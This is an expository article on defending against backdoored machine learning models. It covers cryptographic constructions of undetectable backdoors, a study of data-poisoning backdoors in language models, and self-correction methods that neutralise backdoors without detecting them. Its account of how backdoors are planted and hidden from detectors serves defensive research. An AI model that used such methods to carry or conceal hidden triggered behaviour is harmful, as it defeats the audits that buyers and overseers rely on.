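# Removing backdoors from machine learning models without detecting them: self-correction and Fourier relearning

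## Backdoored models and the case for removal without detection

A backdoor in a machine learning model is adversarial behaviour on selected inputs, hidden in a model that remains accurate on average. The danger comes mostly from outsourcing. Many organisations lack the data, hardware and expertise to train a good model, so they buy one from a specialist or download one from a public repository, and they cannot see how the supplier made it. Security researchers have spent years developing both backdoors and detectors for them, without a clear advantage for either. Since 2022 cryptographers have also proved that in some settings no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. These results have drawn attention to defences that do not rely on detection. Such defences treat any model from an untrusted party as possibly corrupt, and process it in a way that would remove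 a backdoor if there were one.

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. The population distribution is the distribution of inputs and correct labels on which the buyer means to use the model. The ground truth is the correct labelling, which the attacker does not control. The population loss is the model's average error on inputs from the population distribution. For yes-or-no labels, it is the probability that f(x) differs from the correct label y on a random input from that distribution. A clean sample is an input with its correct label, drawn from the population distribution, that the attacker cannot tamper with. To query a model is to get its output on a chosen input without seeing its code or weights, which cryptographers also call black-box access. The buyer has a model that may contain a backdoor, can query it freely, and can compare its outputs with the labels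 of some clean samples.

### A fraud screener that is right nine times in ten

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the central work on this kind of defence, illustrates the problem with an example in which the US Internal Revenue Service wants a model to screen tax filings. A human auditor reviews the filings that the model flags, and the rest go through without further examination. The agency lacks the skill to build the model, so it hires a company named Eve, which delivers one that classifies 90% of randomly sampled filings correctly.

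Eve can abuse the job in two ways. It can build secret lists into the model, so that filings from favoured people always pass and filings from disfavoured people usually trigger an audit. Or it can run a tax evasion service. For every filing, there is a tiny change that makes the model return "not fraud", such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Finding that change requires a secret key, which Eve charges customers to use.

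Measuring accuracy is a poor way to catch either scheme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people file and Eve's list of favoured people has 1,000 names. Even if all of them are cheats whom an honest model would have caught, the list raises the error rate across the population by only 0.001 percentage points, for example from 10% to 10.001%. Detecting that difference by random sampling would take on the order of a billion labelled filings, which is more than exist. The agency would also need to know what an honest model's error rate would have been, and it doesn't. The evasion service is even harder to catch this way, because a random sample will almost never include an address in exactly the keyed spelling.

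Eve also doesn't have to add any errors. A model with 90% accuracy is wrong on a tenth of all filings, and many different functions have that same loss. Eve can pick the one whose mistakes benefit her. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure that adversarially selects one function from all those with loss below some bound ε₀. The definition is deliberately broad and covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Someone who cares about one particular filing can't rely on the accuracy figure, because it is an average over all filings and the attacker chooses which ones the model gets wrong.

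### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in two settings, the buyer cannot find the backdoor even with cleverer methods than spot checks.

In the first case, the tester can only query the model. The result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker with the backdoor key can change any input slightly and get a different output, but without the key, no feasible amount of querying will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Backdoors of this type can also survive some further training by the buyer.

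In the second setting, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The guarantee is stronger but covers far fewer kinds of models. One construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that fits a simple model on top of randomly chosen waves of the input, and the other applies to networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The first construction is undetectable if the problem of Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Learning With Errors (LWE) asks for a secret vector given many linear equations in it, each slightly wrong. The continuous version is similar but uses real numbers, and it is hard if lattice problems, such as finding very short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are hard. The second construction relies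 on the hardness of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly higher variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates.

All of these guarantees are computational, so a tester with unlimited computing time could tell the models apart. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended undetectability to testers with unlimited computing time for a class of deep networks. They compare the honest and backdoored weights using total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the distance is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a layer that takes a million numbers down to a hundred, this is around 1%. The distance limits the advantage any tester can have in telling the models apart. Adding up the squares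 of the first layer's entries achieves roughly this advantage, so the distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A buyer who tests a single copy of the model still learns almost nothing about whether it is backdoored.

The theorem holds only if the first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that training leaves unchanged, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. The backdoor also differs from Eve's address trick. The trainer keeps a secret vector z, and adding z to any input x gives a distant input on which the model's output is nearly the same. An attacker could use this to make a doctored file pass for a very different, innocent one, but not to flip an answer with a tiny change.

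Bogdanov and colleagues also rely on LWE, not to hide the backdoor, which requires no assumption, but to show that nobody without z can find such pairs of inputs in reasonable time. They report that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features fails this standard, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Neither paper covers the networks people mostly download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a backdoor for pre-trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. The backdoor's undetectability again follows from the hardness of Sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with a mean advantage of 0.12 across the configurations tested,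 where guessing scores 0. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a loss at the upper end might well make a careful buyer suspicious. The proof also has a weakness, because it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the attacker has added random noise, not with the original weights themselves. The justification is that a fair detector must accept the noisy copy because it computes the same function as the original.

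### Whether the lattice results of 2026 change this

Two of these results rely on lattice problems being hard. In August, Simon (2026) announced a quantum algorithm in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* that would have solved one of these problems, LWE, quickly. But Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm cannot recover even one bit of the secret with a useful advantage over guessing, and that the same holds for a much broader class of algorithms.

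The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November is real, but it targets structured lattices, and the backdoor proofs rely on unstructured ones. Practical cryptosystems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new quantum algorithm exploits this regularity and gains an advantage only when the algebraic structure is far larger than in deployed systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, put the running time at n^O(log n) for a fixed number of structured components of size n, which is much faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no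 better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. The matrix that Bogdanov and colleagues use has independent random entries, so it has no algebraic pattern to exploit.

There are also new classical attacks, which follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, describes these attacks and extends them to unstructured LWE. They reduce the exponent of the running time by about the square root of a logarithm. They are still far from polynomial time, and the main theorem on statistically undetectable backdoors assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

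So the assumptions stand for now. If LWE were broken, only some of the results would be affected. The proof that the random Fourier features backdoor is hidden would no longer hold. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay equally hidden, but its owner would no longer be the only one able to use it. Honest first layers also contain vectors like z, so finding one would not prove that anybody planted it. The Sparse PCA results do not involve lattices, and the query-only result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

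### The objection from poisoned data

In a separate challenge from October 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, can never give the attacker a cryptographic advantage. In data poisoning, the attacker slips mislabelled examples into the training set, and the model learns from them a rule for which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. Kaneko reasons that a training procedure that installs this rule from labelled examples is itself an algorithm for learning it, so a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training cannot install it.

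Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction accuracy rose together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof requires the defender to have the weights, know the training procedure, and hold labelled examples of triggered inputs from the same distribution that the attacker trained on. The tax office has no such examples until it has caught some of Eve's customers. More important, the proof assumes that the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels. Kaneko states that the 2022 constructions use other channels, the training randomness and the weights, and a supplier who does all the training controls both. The result also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing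 a backdoor. It helps a buyer who trains a model in-house on data scraped from the web, but does little for the buyer of Eve's model.

### Washing hands

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, though the idea can seem odd. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir compared it to washing hands. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

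A similar move is possible for models because a backdoored model is still mostly right. The attacker cannot corrupt a large share of the answers without lowering the accuracy, the one property that the buyer can easily check. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the check takes on the order of 1/ε₀² clean samples, or about a hundred for a loss of 10%. So the suspect model probably gives a good answer on a random input. Since the 1980s, self-correcting programs for arithmetic have worked out the answer on a chosen input from the answers on random ones. If the buyer could do the same for the label of a chosen filing, they would not need the model's answer on that filing, which Eve may have corrupted. The aim is a result that is essentially the same whether or not Eve planted a backdoor.

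Unlike soap, which works on everyone's hands, this procedure works only when the ground truth has enough mathematical structure to relate the label at one point to the labels at others. This is the scheme's only security assumption, and it concerns the task rather than the supplier.

A mitigator is an algorithm that uses access to a suspect model to produce trustworthy predictions. Discarding the suspect model and training a new one on clean samples would qualify, so a mitigator is worth having only if it uses far fewer resources than that. Mitigation can be global or local. Global mitigation produces a whole clean model, so the tax office would run it once and replace Eve's model with the result. Local mitigation produces a trustworthy label for one given input. The office would keep Eve's model in service behind a wrapper, which would respond to each incoming filing by querying the model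 on other, randomly chosen filings and combining the answers into a verdict. The wrapper would have to make new queries for every filing, but the office would never have to work out an entire model, and labeling a single filing this way can take far less work.

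## Self-correcting programs and random self-reducibility

A function is randomly self-reducible if an efficient algorithm can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. This technique comes from the cryptography of the early 1980s. Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, traces the property to four problems in number theory: factoring, discrete logarithms, the RSA function and quadratic residuosity.

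### A box that guesses slightly better than chance

A number q is a quadratic residue modulo N if some square leaves remainder q when divided by N. If N is the product of two large secret primes, a quick calculation shows that about half of all numbers are non-residues. The remaining half contains residues and non-residues in equal parts, and nobody knows a fast way to tell them apart without the primes. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) built a cipher that hides each bit of a message in a random number from this remaining half. The cipher is safe only if residues and non-residues are hard to tell apart for randomly chosen numbers, not just for a few.

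To prove that random numbers are as hard to classify as any others, they imagined a "magic box" that classifies random numbers correctly slightly more than half the time. Its user can generate random residues by squaring random numbers, and so can measure how often the box outputs "residue" for them. To classify a particular number q, the user multiplies it by many random squares and puts the products into the box. The products are random residues if q is a residue, and random non-residues from the unsorted half if q is a non-residue from that half.

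Suppose the box outputs "residue" for 55% of residues and 45% of non-residues. Then, out of 10,000 products, it will output "residue" for about 5,500 if q is a residue and about 4,500 if it isn't, with a standard deviation of only about 50. So a box that is right 55% of the time on average can be used to classify every q with near certainty, even a q that the box always gets wrong.

Goldwasser and Micali used this argument to prove hardness: if no efficient algorithm can classify every q, then none can beat guessing on random ones. The same argument also gives a way to repair an unreliable program, and by the end of the decade computer scientists worried about software bugs were using it for that.

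### Checking, testing and correcting

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began in 1989 with a more modest aim, program checking. A checker tests whether one output of a program is correct. A grant abstract in the database Grantome illustrates this with graph isomorphism, the question of whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. If the program answers yes and supplies the renaming, the user can try it. If it answers no, the user can secretly pick one of the two networks, scramble its names and ask the program whether the result matches the first network. A correct program will always identify the user's pick if the networks really differ, but if they are the same, the scrambled copy carries no information about which one was picked, so the program can do no better than chance.

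A checker can detect a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed two procedures that go further. The MIT course notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* describe self-testing as convincing the user that a program is correct on most inputs, and self-correcting as turning such a program into one that is correct on all inputs.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the exact definitions. The error of a program P that is supposed to compute f is the probability that P(x) differs from f(x) on a random x. A self-tester has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. With probability at least 1 − β, it passes a program whose error is at most ε₁ and fails one whose error is at least ε₂. If the error is between the thresholds, the tester may do either. A self-corrector has a single tolerance ε. If the error of P is at most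 ε, the corrector outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − β for every input x.

The definition is useful against backdoors because it applies to every input x. The probability is over the corrector's own coin tosses, not the choice of x, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses x. Both procedures must also run faster than any correct program for f, not counting their calls to P, since otherwise the user could compute f directly without P.

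A self-tester doesn't need correct answers to compare with the program's outputs. If f is linear, meaning that f(x₁ + x₂) = f(x₁) + f(x₂), the tester can check whether the program P satisfies the same equation at random points. A program that always outputs zero would pass this test, so for remainders modulo R the tester also checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1. Warmbrand's tester for modular multiplication needs about 6,900 rounds of the linearity test at 99% confidence. It passes programs with an error rate below 1/864 and fails those with an error rate above 1/16.

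TIFR (2009), lecture notes from the Tata Institute, describe a test for polynomials of low degree. The test picks a random line through the input space and accepts if the program's values along it fit such a polynomial. An older version used only lines parallel to an axis. It was weak against functions that violate the degree limit along just one of the m axes, because it picked that axis with probability only 1/m.

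Tests like these show that a program is close to some linear function or some polynomial. Showing that it is close to the right one requires an extra fact about f, such as the rule for z + 1, and nobody has such a fact about tax fraud. The buyer of a model can instead measure its error directly on clean samples, so backdoor removal borrows only the correction step.

### The linear case over bits

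Take inputs that are strings of n bits, and let f(x) be the parity of a fixed but unknown set of positions: 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, adds their parities by the same rule. So f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any string r, and since adding f(r) twice cancels it,

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r).

For example, suppose the parity is taken over the first, third and fourth of four bits, and let x = 1100, which has parity 1. If r = 0110, then x + r = 1010. The parities of x + r and r are 0 and 1, which add up to 1, the parity of x.

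The corrector works without being given the positions. It draws r uniformly at random, queries P at x + r and at r, and adds the two answers to get one vote. Suppose an attacker chooses which 10% of inputs P gets wrong, and x is one of them. Since r is uniformly random, P is wrong at r with probability 0.1. Adding a fixed x only shuffles the list of all strings, so x + r is also uniformly random, and P is wrong there with probability 0.1 too. Even if these two errors are correlated, the chance that at least one occurs is at most 0.2, so each vote is right with probability at least 0.8.

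Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of independent votes is far from its expected value. With N votes, each right with probability 0.8, the chance that half or fewer are right is at most exp(−2N × 0.3²). For 50 votes, which take 100 queries, this bound is exp(−9), or about 0.0001. For 100 votes, it is about 1.5 in 100 million.

The value of P at x has little effect on the result, since the corrector queries x only if r is all zeros or equal to x. Corrupting the inputs near x doesn't help the attacker either, because adding a random r changes about half the bits of x. However, P has to be a fixed function. A copy of Eve's model on the tax office's own computers is fixed, but a service that Eve hosts may not be, since she could make each answer depend on earlier queries.

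*Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026) notes that this kind of vote works whenever P's accuracy is above 3/4. At an accuracy of 3/4 + c, each vote is right with probability at least 1/2 + 2c, and on the order of 1/c² votes are enough. Over bits, queries alone can't lower this threshold, because two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A program that matches one of them on half of those inputs and the other on the rest is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, whichever of the two is correct.

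### Errors that fall at random and errors that somebody places

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce self-correction with a different example, addition modulo n, which assumes more about the errors. The program P takes two numbers and a sign, and it returns wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, which chance picks independently. The corrected program for addition is

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)),

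with a new random u each time. If all three calls are right, the result is (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. This happens with probability of about 0.85³, or 0.61, so a majority over many runs is very likely to be right. The error bound also has a tiny term that depends on n and that repetition can't reduce. It allows for the bad luck of an x or y around which the errors happen to cluster.

An attacker can make C fail on a chosen x by corrupting a small fraction of pairs. In the inner call P(x, +, u), u changes from run to run but x stays the same, so the call uses only the n pairs that begin with x, out of n² possible pairs. Random errors will spoil about 15% of those n pairs, but an attacker can spoil all of them by corrupting only 1/n of all pairs, or one in a million if n is a million. If P returns x + u + 1 for every u and is otherwise correct, then C returns x + y + 1 on practically every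 run. The majority answer is therefore wrong, and more votes won't change it.

The outer call has a similar weakness, since its two arguments always add up to x + y. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, who co-wrote the central work, describes a faulty calculator with the same problem. The user computes (x + r) + (y − r) for many random r and takes the most common result, but an attacker could corrupt every pair that adds up to x + y. Both examples illustrate the idea, and the security proofs don't rely on them.

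The corrector for modular multiplication that Warmbrand describes avoids the problem by randomising both arguments. It splits x into random parts x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, calls P to multiply each part of x by each part of y, and adds the four results. To find 3 × 5 modulo 7, it might split 3 into 6 + 4 and 5 into 2 + 3. The four products modulo 7 are 5, 4, 1 and 5, which add up to 15, or 1 modulo 7, the correct answer. Each call on its own receives a uniformly random pair, so if P is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four calls are right with probability at least 3/4, wherever the errors are. A majority vote over about 110 runs, or 440 calls, reduces the failure probability to below 1 in 10,000.

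*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. A random self-reduction consists of k query rules, which turn x and some random bits into the inputs u₁ to uₖ, and a recovery rule, which computes f(x) from f(u₁) to f(uₖ). The queries may depend on one another, but each one, taken by itself, must be uniformly distributed over the whole input domain (a uniform marginal), a requirement that the modular-addition example violates. When this requirement holds, an attacker who corrupts a fraction ε of inputs, in any pattern, can spoil a vote with probability at most kε.

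Errors are much easier to correct when they fall at random. In *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, Nareddy and Mishra (2025) start with a complete table of answers to a problem such as satisfiability (whether a logical formula can be made true), with almost half the answers randomly corrupted. They recover the right answer for every formula in polynomial time, with overwhelming probability over where the errors fall. Their method uses the fact that renaming a formula's variables doesn't change the answer, so the renamed copies give many separate readings of it. But an attacker targeting one formula could corrupt all its renamed copies while changing very little of the table. When errors can be in the worst places, no efficient corrector that chooses its queries in advance can exist for these problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity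 theorists think very unlikely.

### Polynomials over a finite field

*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) covers polynomials, which can express much more than parity. The inputs are lists of n numbers from a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, where one can add, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The ground truth f is a polynomial of degree d, and the user wants its value at a chosen input x*. According to Erata and colleagues, Richard Lipton had already observed in 1989 that d + 1 random queries are enough to find this value if the field has more than d + 1 elements.

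The corrector draws a random direction b, again a list of n field elements, and considers the line x* + t·b, which passes through x* at t = 0. It queries the suspect model at t = 1, 2, ..., d + 1. Along the line, f is a single-variable polynomial g(t) of degree at most d, so d + 1 values determine it. The corrector works out g from the answers and evaluates g(0), which equals f(x*). It queries the model at x* only if b is zero.

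Each query on its own is uniformly distributed. For a fixed nonzero t, t·b takes every possible value equally often as b varies, and adding x* only shifts these values. Two queries together determine x*, since x* is twice the point at t = 1 minus the point at t = 2. But a fixed model answers each query separately, so its answers cannot depend on this relation.

Here is the method at work modulo 11, with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 3, which has degree 2. Let x* = (2, 5) and let the random direction be (1, 3). The three queries are (3, 8), (4, 0) and (5, 3), and a correct model returns 5, 3 and 7. For any polynomial of degree at most 2,

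g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3).

This gives 3·5 − 3·3 + 7 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. It matches the true value, 2·5 + 3 = 13. If the model had returned 6 instead of 3 at (4, 0), the result would have been 4. A single wrong answer always makes the result wrong, because the three multipliers are non-zero modulo 11.

Accuracy therefore matters more as the degree rises. Alam and Saalmann assume an error rate of at most 1/(3(d + 1)). The d + 1 queries then include a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3, so each vote is right with probability at least 2/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, 166 such votes bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1 in 10,000. The condition allows an error of 11% at degree 2, 8% at degree 3 and 0.3% at degree 100. Eve's model, which is wrong on 10% of filings, meets this condition only up to degree 2. At degree 3, each vote uses four queries and is still right with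 probability at least 0.6, so majority voting still works but needs more votes. *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs (1996)* raises a related objection, that the method needs too many queries for polynomials of large degree.

At low degree, though, correcting one value takes far fewer queries than learning the whole polynomial. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables has up to 176,851 coefficients, and learning it from its values would take about that many queries. The corrector gets one value with 4 queries per vote, or 664 queries for 166 votes. For real-valued inputs, the line needs more careful sampling, because evenly spaced points on it no longer have the right distribution.

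### Programs that are wrong most of the time

Since 2022 researchers have also extracted correct answers from programs that are wrong on most inputs, chiefly for matrix multiplication and other linear problems. Suppose a program meant to multiply a vector by a fixed matrix M is right for only 1% of vectors, the good inputs. Voting over pairs of random queries fails because almost every pair includes a wrong answer. The 2022 approach, which Asadi and colleagues summarise, instead uses a theorem from additive combinatorics. However scattered the good inputs are, there is a large subspace in which every vector can be written in many ways by adding and subtracting a few of them. If the corrector tries enough random decompositions of such a vector, one of them will probably use only good inputs. The corrector then has to find the right answer in a long list of mostly wrong ones.

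For matrix multiplication this is easy, because checking a product takes fewer steps than computing it. To check whether C = AB for n-by-n matrices, one can draw a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. That takes on the order of n² steps, and a few repetitions will catch almost any error.

*Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) gives a simpler corrector. It takes a random walk through matrices, adding a random low-rank matrix at each step, for instance one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The effect of each addition on the product takes little computation to undo, and the walk soon reaches matrices on which the program succeeds. If the program takes time T and is right on a fraction α of random inputs, the total running time is on the order of (T + n²)/α. Using a program that is right 1% of the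 time therefore takes roughly a hundred times as long as using a perfect one. The best earlier method was slower by a factor of about log²(1/α).

No such method can work in general without some access to the true function. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to multiply a matrix by a vector but outputs zero for every vector. If only the first row of the matrix is nonzero, then over bits zero is the right answer for half of all vectors, whichever nonzero row it is. Querying the program therefore gives no information about that row, so the corrector has to look at the matrix itself.

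The user of a classifier usually has no such way to tell which answer is right. The tax office could check a "not fraud" verdict only by auditing the filing, which is the work the model is supposed to save. A list of candidate answers doesn't help when there are only two labels, because a list of both always contains the right one. Clean samples have correct labels, but they are random filings, not the one in question. These methods can therefore correct a classifier at a single chosen input only if they start from a model that is right on most inputs.

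## What it means for a backdoor to be removed

The self-correctors of 1990 output the correct value f(x) on every input with high probability. No fraud screener can meet that standard, because an honest taxpayer and a lying one can submit identical filings, so the filing alone doesn't always determine the correct label. Low population loss is an easier standard, but Eve's backdoored model already meets it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider a backdoor removed if the buyer ends up with essentially the same model as if it had come from a source that Eve had no influence over.

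### A clean model to compare with

Canonicalization replaces Eve's adversarial choice among the accurate functions with the defender's choice. For each population distribution, the defender specifies a canonical distribution over clean models. Models drawn from it must have low loss, and its definition must not refer to the suspect model.

One candidate for the canonical distribution is the distribution of models the tax office would get by honestly training on its own audited filings. These models would vary a little depending on which filings were in the sample. Another candidate is a uniformly random choice among all models with loss at most ε₁. Nobody has to draw a model from the canonical distribution, but it has to exist for the mitigator's output to be close to it.

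### The order of the quantifiers

Formally, a mitigator is a randomised algorithm that can query the suspect model f and draw clean samples. It receives the problem size n, such as the number of input variables, and the security parameter s, and it must run in time polynomial in n and s. A local mitigator also receives the input x* that needs a label. The definition also uses negligible functions, such as 2⁻ˢ, which eventually fall below 1/sᵏ for every fixed k as s grows.

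A mitigator is secure for a family of population distributions, and takes loss ε₀ to loss ε₁, if

1. there is a negligible function μ such that,
2. for every size n and every population distribution in the family,
3. there is a canonical distribution such that,
4. for every security parameter s
5. and every suspect model f with loss at most ε₀,
6. the distribution of the mitigator's output differs from the canonical distribution by at most μ(s), and the output's loss is below ε₁ except with probability at most μ(s).

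Each choice in this list may depend only on the earlier ones. Eve chooses the suspect model last, so she may know the population distribution, the mitigator's code, the canonical distribution and s. The only things she does not know are the mitigator's coin tosses and the clean samples it will draw. She may also have unlimited computing time, because "every suspect model" includes functions that nobody could find efficiently. The guarantee therefore needs no cryptographic assumption, unlike most of the proofs that backdoors are undetectable.

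The definition fixes the canonical distribution before the suspect model f is chosen. If the order were reversed, the definition would be trivial, because a mitigator that returned f unchanged would satisfy it with f itself as the canonical model. Under the actual order, that mitigator fails. Its output distributions for two different accurate models are at total variation distance 1, so no single canonical distribution can be close to both. By the same reasoning, if a mitigator does satisfy the definition, its output distributions for any two accurate suspect models are within 2μ(s) of each other, even if one model is honest and the other is backdoored.

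The canonical distribution has to be chosen after the population distribution, because a clean model for screening fraud would be useless for reading X-rays. The accuracy condition in the last line is also necessary, because a program that ignores f and labels every filing "not fraud" would be perfectly secure against Eve while catching no fraud.

In their lecture notes, Alam and Saalmann express the same idea with a simulator, a standard device in cryptography. The simulator draws clean samples but has no access to the suspect model, and its output must be statistically close to the mitigator's at every input. If a procedure without Eve's model could have produced practically the same labels, her model has had practically no influence on them. Nobody has to run the simulator, so it can be very slow and may, for instance, train a new model from scratch.

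### Total variation security

The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues allows any dissimilarity function to measure the difference between two distributions. A dissimilarity function is any rule that assigns a non-negative number to a pair of distributions, and it needn't behave like an ordinary distance.

The strictest measure used is total variation distance. Suppose a model from the canonical distribution would clear a given filing with probability 3%, and μ(s) is 2⁻⁴⁰. Whatever Eve does, the mitigated model's probability of clearing that filing differs from 3% by at most about one in a trillion. For a global mitigator, the same bound applies to events involving many filings, such as everyone on Eve's list of favoured people passing.

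Total variation is less suitable for models that output numbers. Suppose Eve's company also sells the tax office a model that estimates the tax a person owes. If the canonical model always returns $4,200.00 for some filing and the mitigated one always returns $4,200.01, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, even though a one-cent difference doesn't matter in practice.

### Cutoff security and what Eve can still do

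For local mitigators with numerical labels, Goldwasser and colleagues define a looser security definition called cutoff loss security. It assumes that the suspect model's error is δ₀ or more with probability at most ε. At every input x*, the mitigator's label must be within δ₁ of the output of a canonical function fixed before the suspect model, except with negligible probability. On random inputs, the mitigator's label may differ from the correct one by δ₁ or more with probability at most ε + μ(s). The allowed probability of large errors therefore barely grows, but the error tolerance usually increases from δ₀ to δ₁.

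With the basic mitigator for linear functions, Eve can still fully control where the label falls within the tolerance. If δ₁ is $100 (the dollar figures here are invented), she can make every client's estimate $90 too low. This may not matter to an office that only wants a rough figure, but if the office audits everyone whose estimated tax exceeds their declared tax by $1,000, a client with a true gap of $1,050 would escape the audit.

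The definition has an optional condition, mean security, which requires the mitigator's average label at each input to equal the canonical label exactly. If the mitigator satisfies it, Eve cannot bias the estimates up or down, though she may still affect their spread.

### Swapping tolerance for distance

A buyer can get a weak form of total variation protection from any cutoff-secure mitigator by rounding the labels at random. This protection is measured in local total variation, which is the largest total variation distance between the two labels' distributions at any single input.

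The procedure, which has a parameter β, takes the mitigator's label y, adds a random offset b drawn uniformly between 0 and βδ₁, and rounds the sum down to a multiple of βδ₁. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the rounded label is accurate to within (1 + β)δ₁ rather than δ₁, and that its local total variation distance from a canonical label rounded the same way is at most 1/β + μ(s).

With δ₁ = $100 and β = 10, the rounded estimates are multiples of $1,000. Suppose the canonical estimate is $4,200 and Eve has pushed the mitigator's estimate down to $4,110. The canonical estimate rounds to $4,000 if the offset is below $800, so it becomes $4,000 with probability 80% and $5,000 with probability 20%. The mitigator's estimate rounds to $4,000 if the offset is below $890, so its probabilities are 89% and 11%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.09, within the guaranteed bound of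 0.1. In general, two labels less than δ₁ apart round differently only if the offset falls in an interval shorter than δ₁, out of a total length of βδ₁.

This requires the office to accept a tolerance of $1,100, eleven times the old one. In return, Eve can change the chance that a given client is picked for audit by at most about 10 percentage points, whatever rule the office uses to pick filings. She can still influence the estimate by changing the odds of how it is rounded. Because this kind of rounding preserves averages, the client's expected estimate is still $4,110.

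The bound also weakens with repeated use. Over ten filings, each with a fresh offset, the chance that Eve changes at least one result can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reducing the distance for a single filing to 1% would require β = 100 and a tolerance of $10,100. A negligible distance isn't practical, because the tolerance it requires would make the labels useless.

Researchers in replicable learning design algorithms that return the same answer when rerun on fresh data, and they use the same trick. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) shifts a grid on the number line by a random amount so that two slightly different estimates usually round to the same point. In *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (2023), the algorithm picks one of 2^ℓ roundings at random. The error grows by a factor of 2^ℓ + 1, and the rounding of each number fails with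 probability at most 1/2^ℓ. With β = 2^ℓ, this is the same tradeoff between error and failure probability.

### Why trust a model that came from Eve?

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a buyer should trust the mitigated model if the buyer would have been happy with a model from the canonical distribution and the dissimilarity function captures everything about the labels that the buyer cares about. Under those conditions, a distribution negligibly far from the canonical one is as good as the canonical one, whatever its origin. This is their reply to a sceptic who accepts the proofs but still thinks it reckless to rely on anything made from Eve's model.

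They compare this with the argument for differential privacy, which adds some randomness to published statistics so that the results are essentially the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. People can therefore share their records. Organisations already rely on this argument. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy a relatively mature technology and lists large technology companies and the US Census Bureau among its users.

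Differential privacy measures the difference between two distributions by the largest logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the same event. If the limit is 0.1, an event's probability can rise from 50% to about 55%. Goldwasser and colleagues rank this kind of protection below their total variation security and above cutoff security. This ranking is fair for typical settings, although strictly neither differential privacy nor total variation security implies the other. For example, an impossible event can become barely possible with a negligible total variation distance, but a limit on the ratio rules this out.

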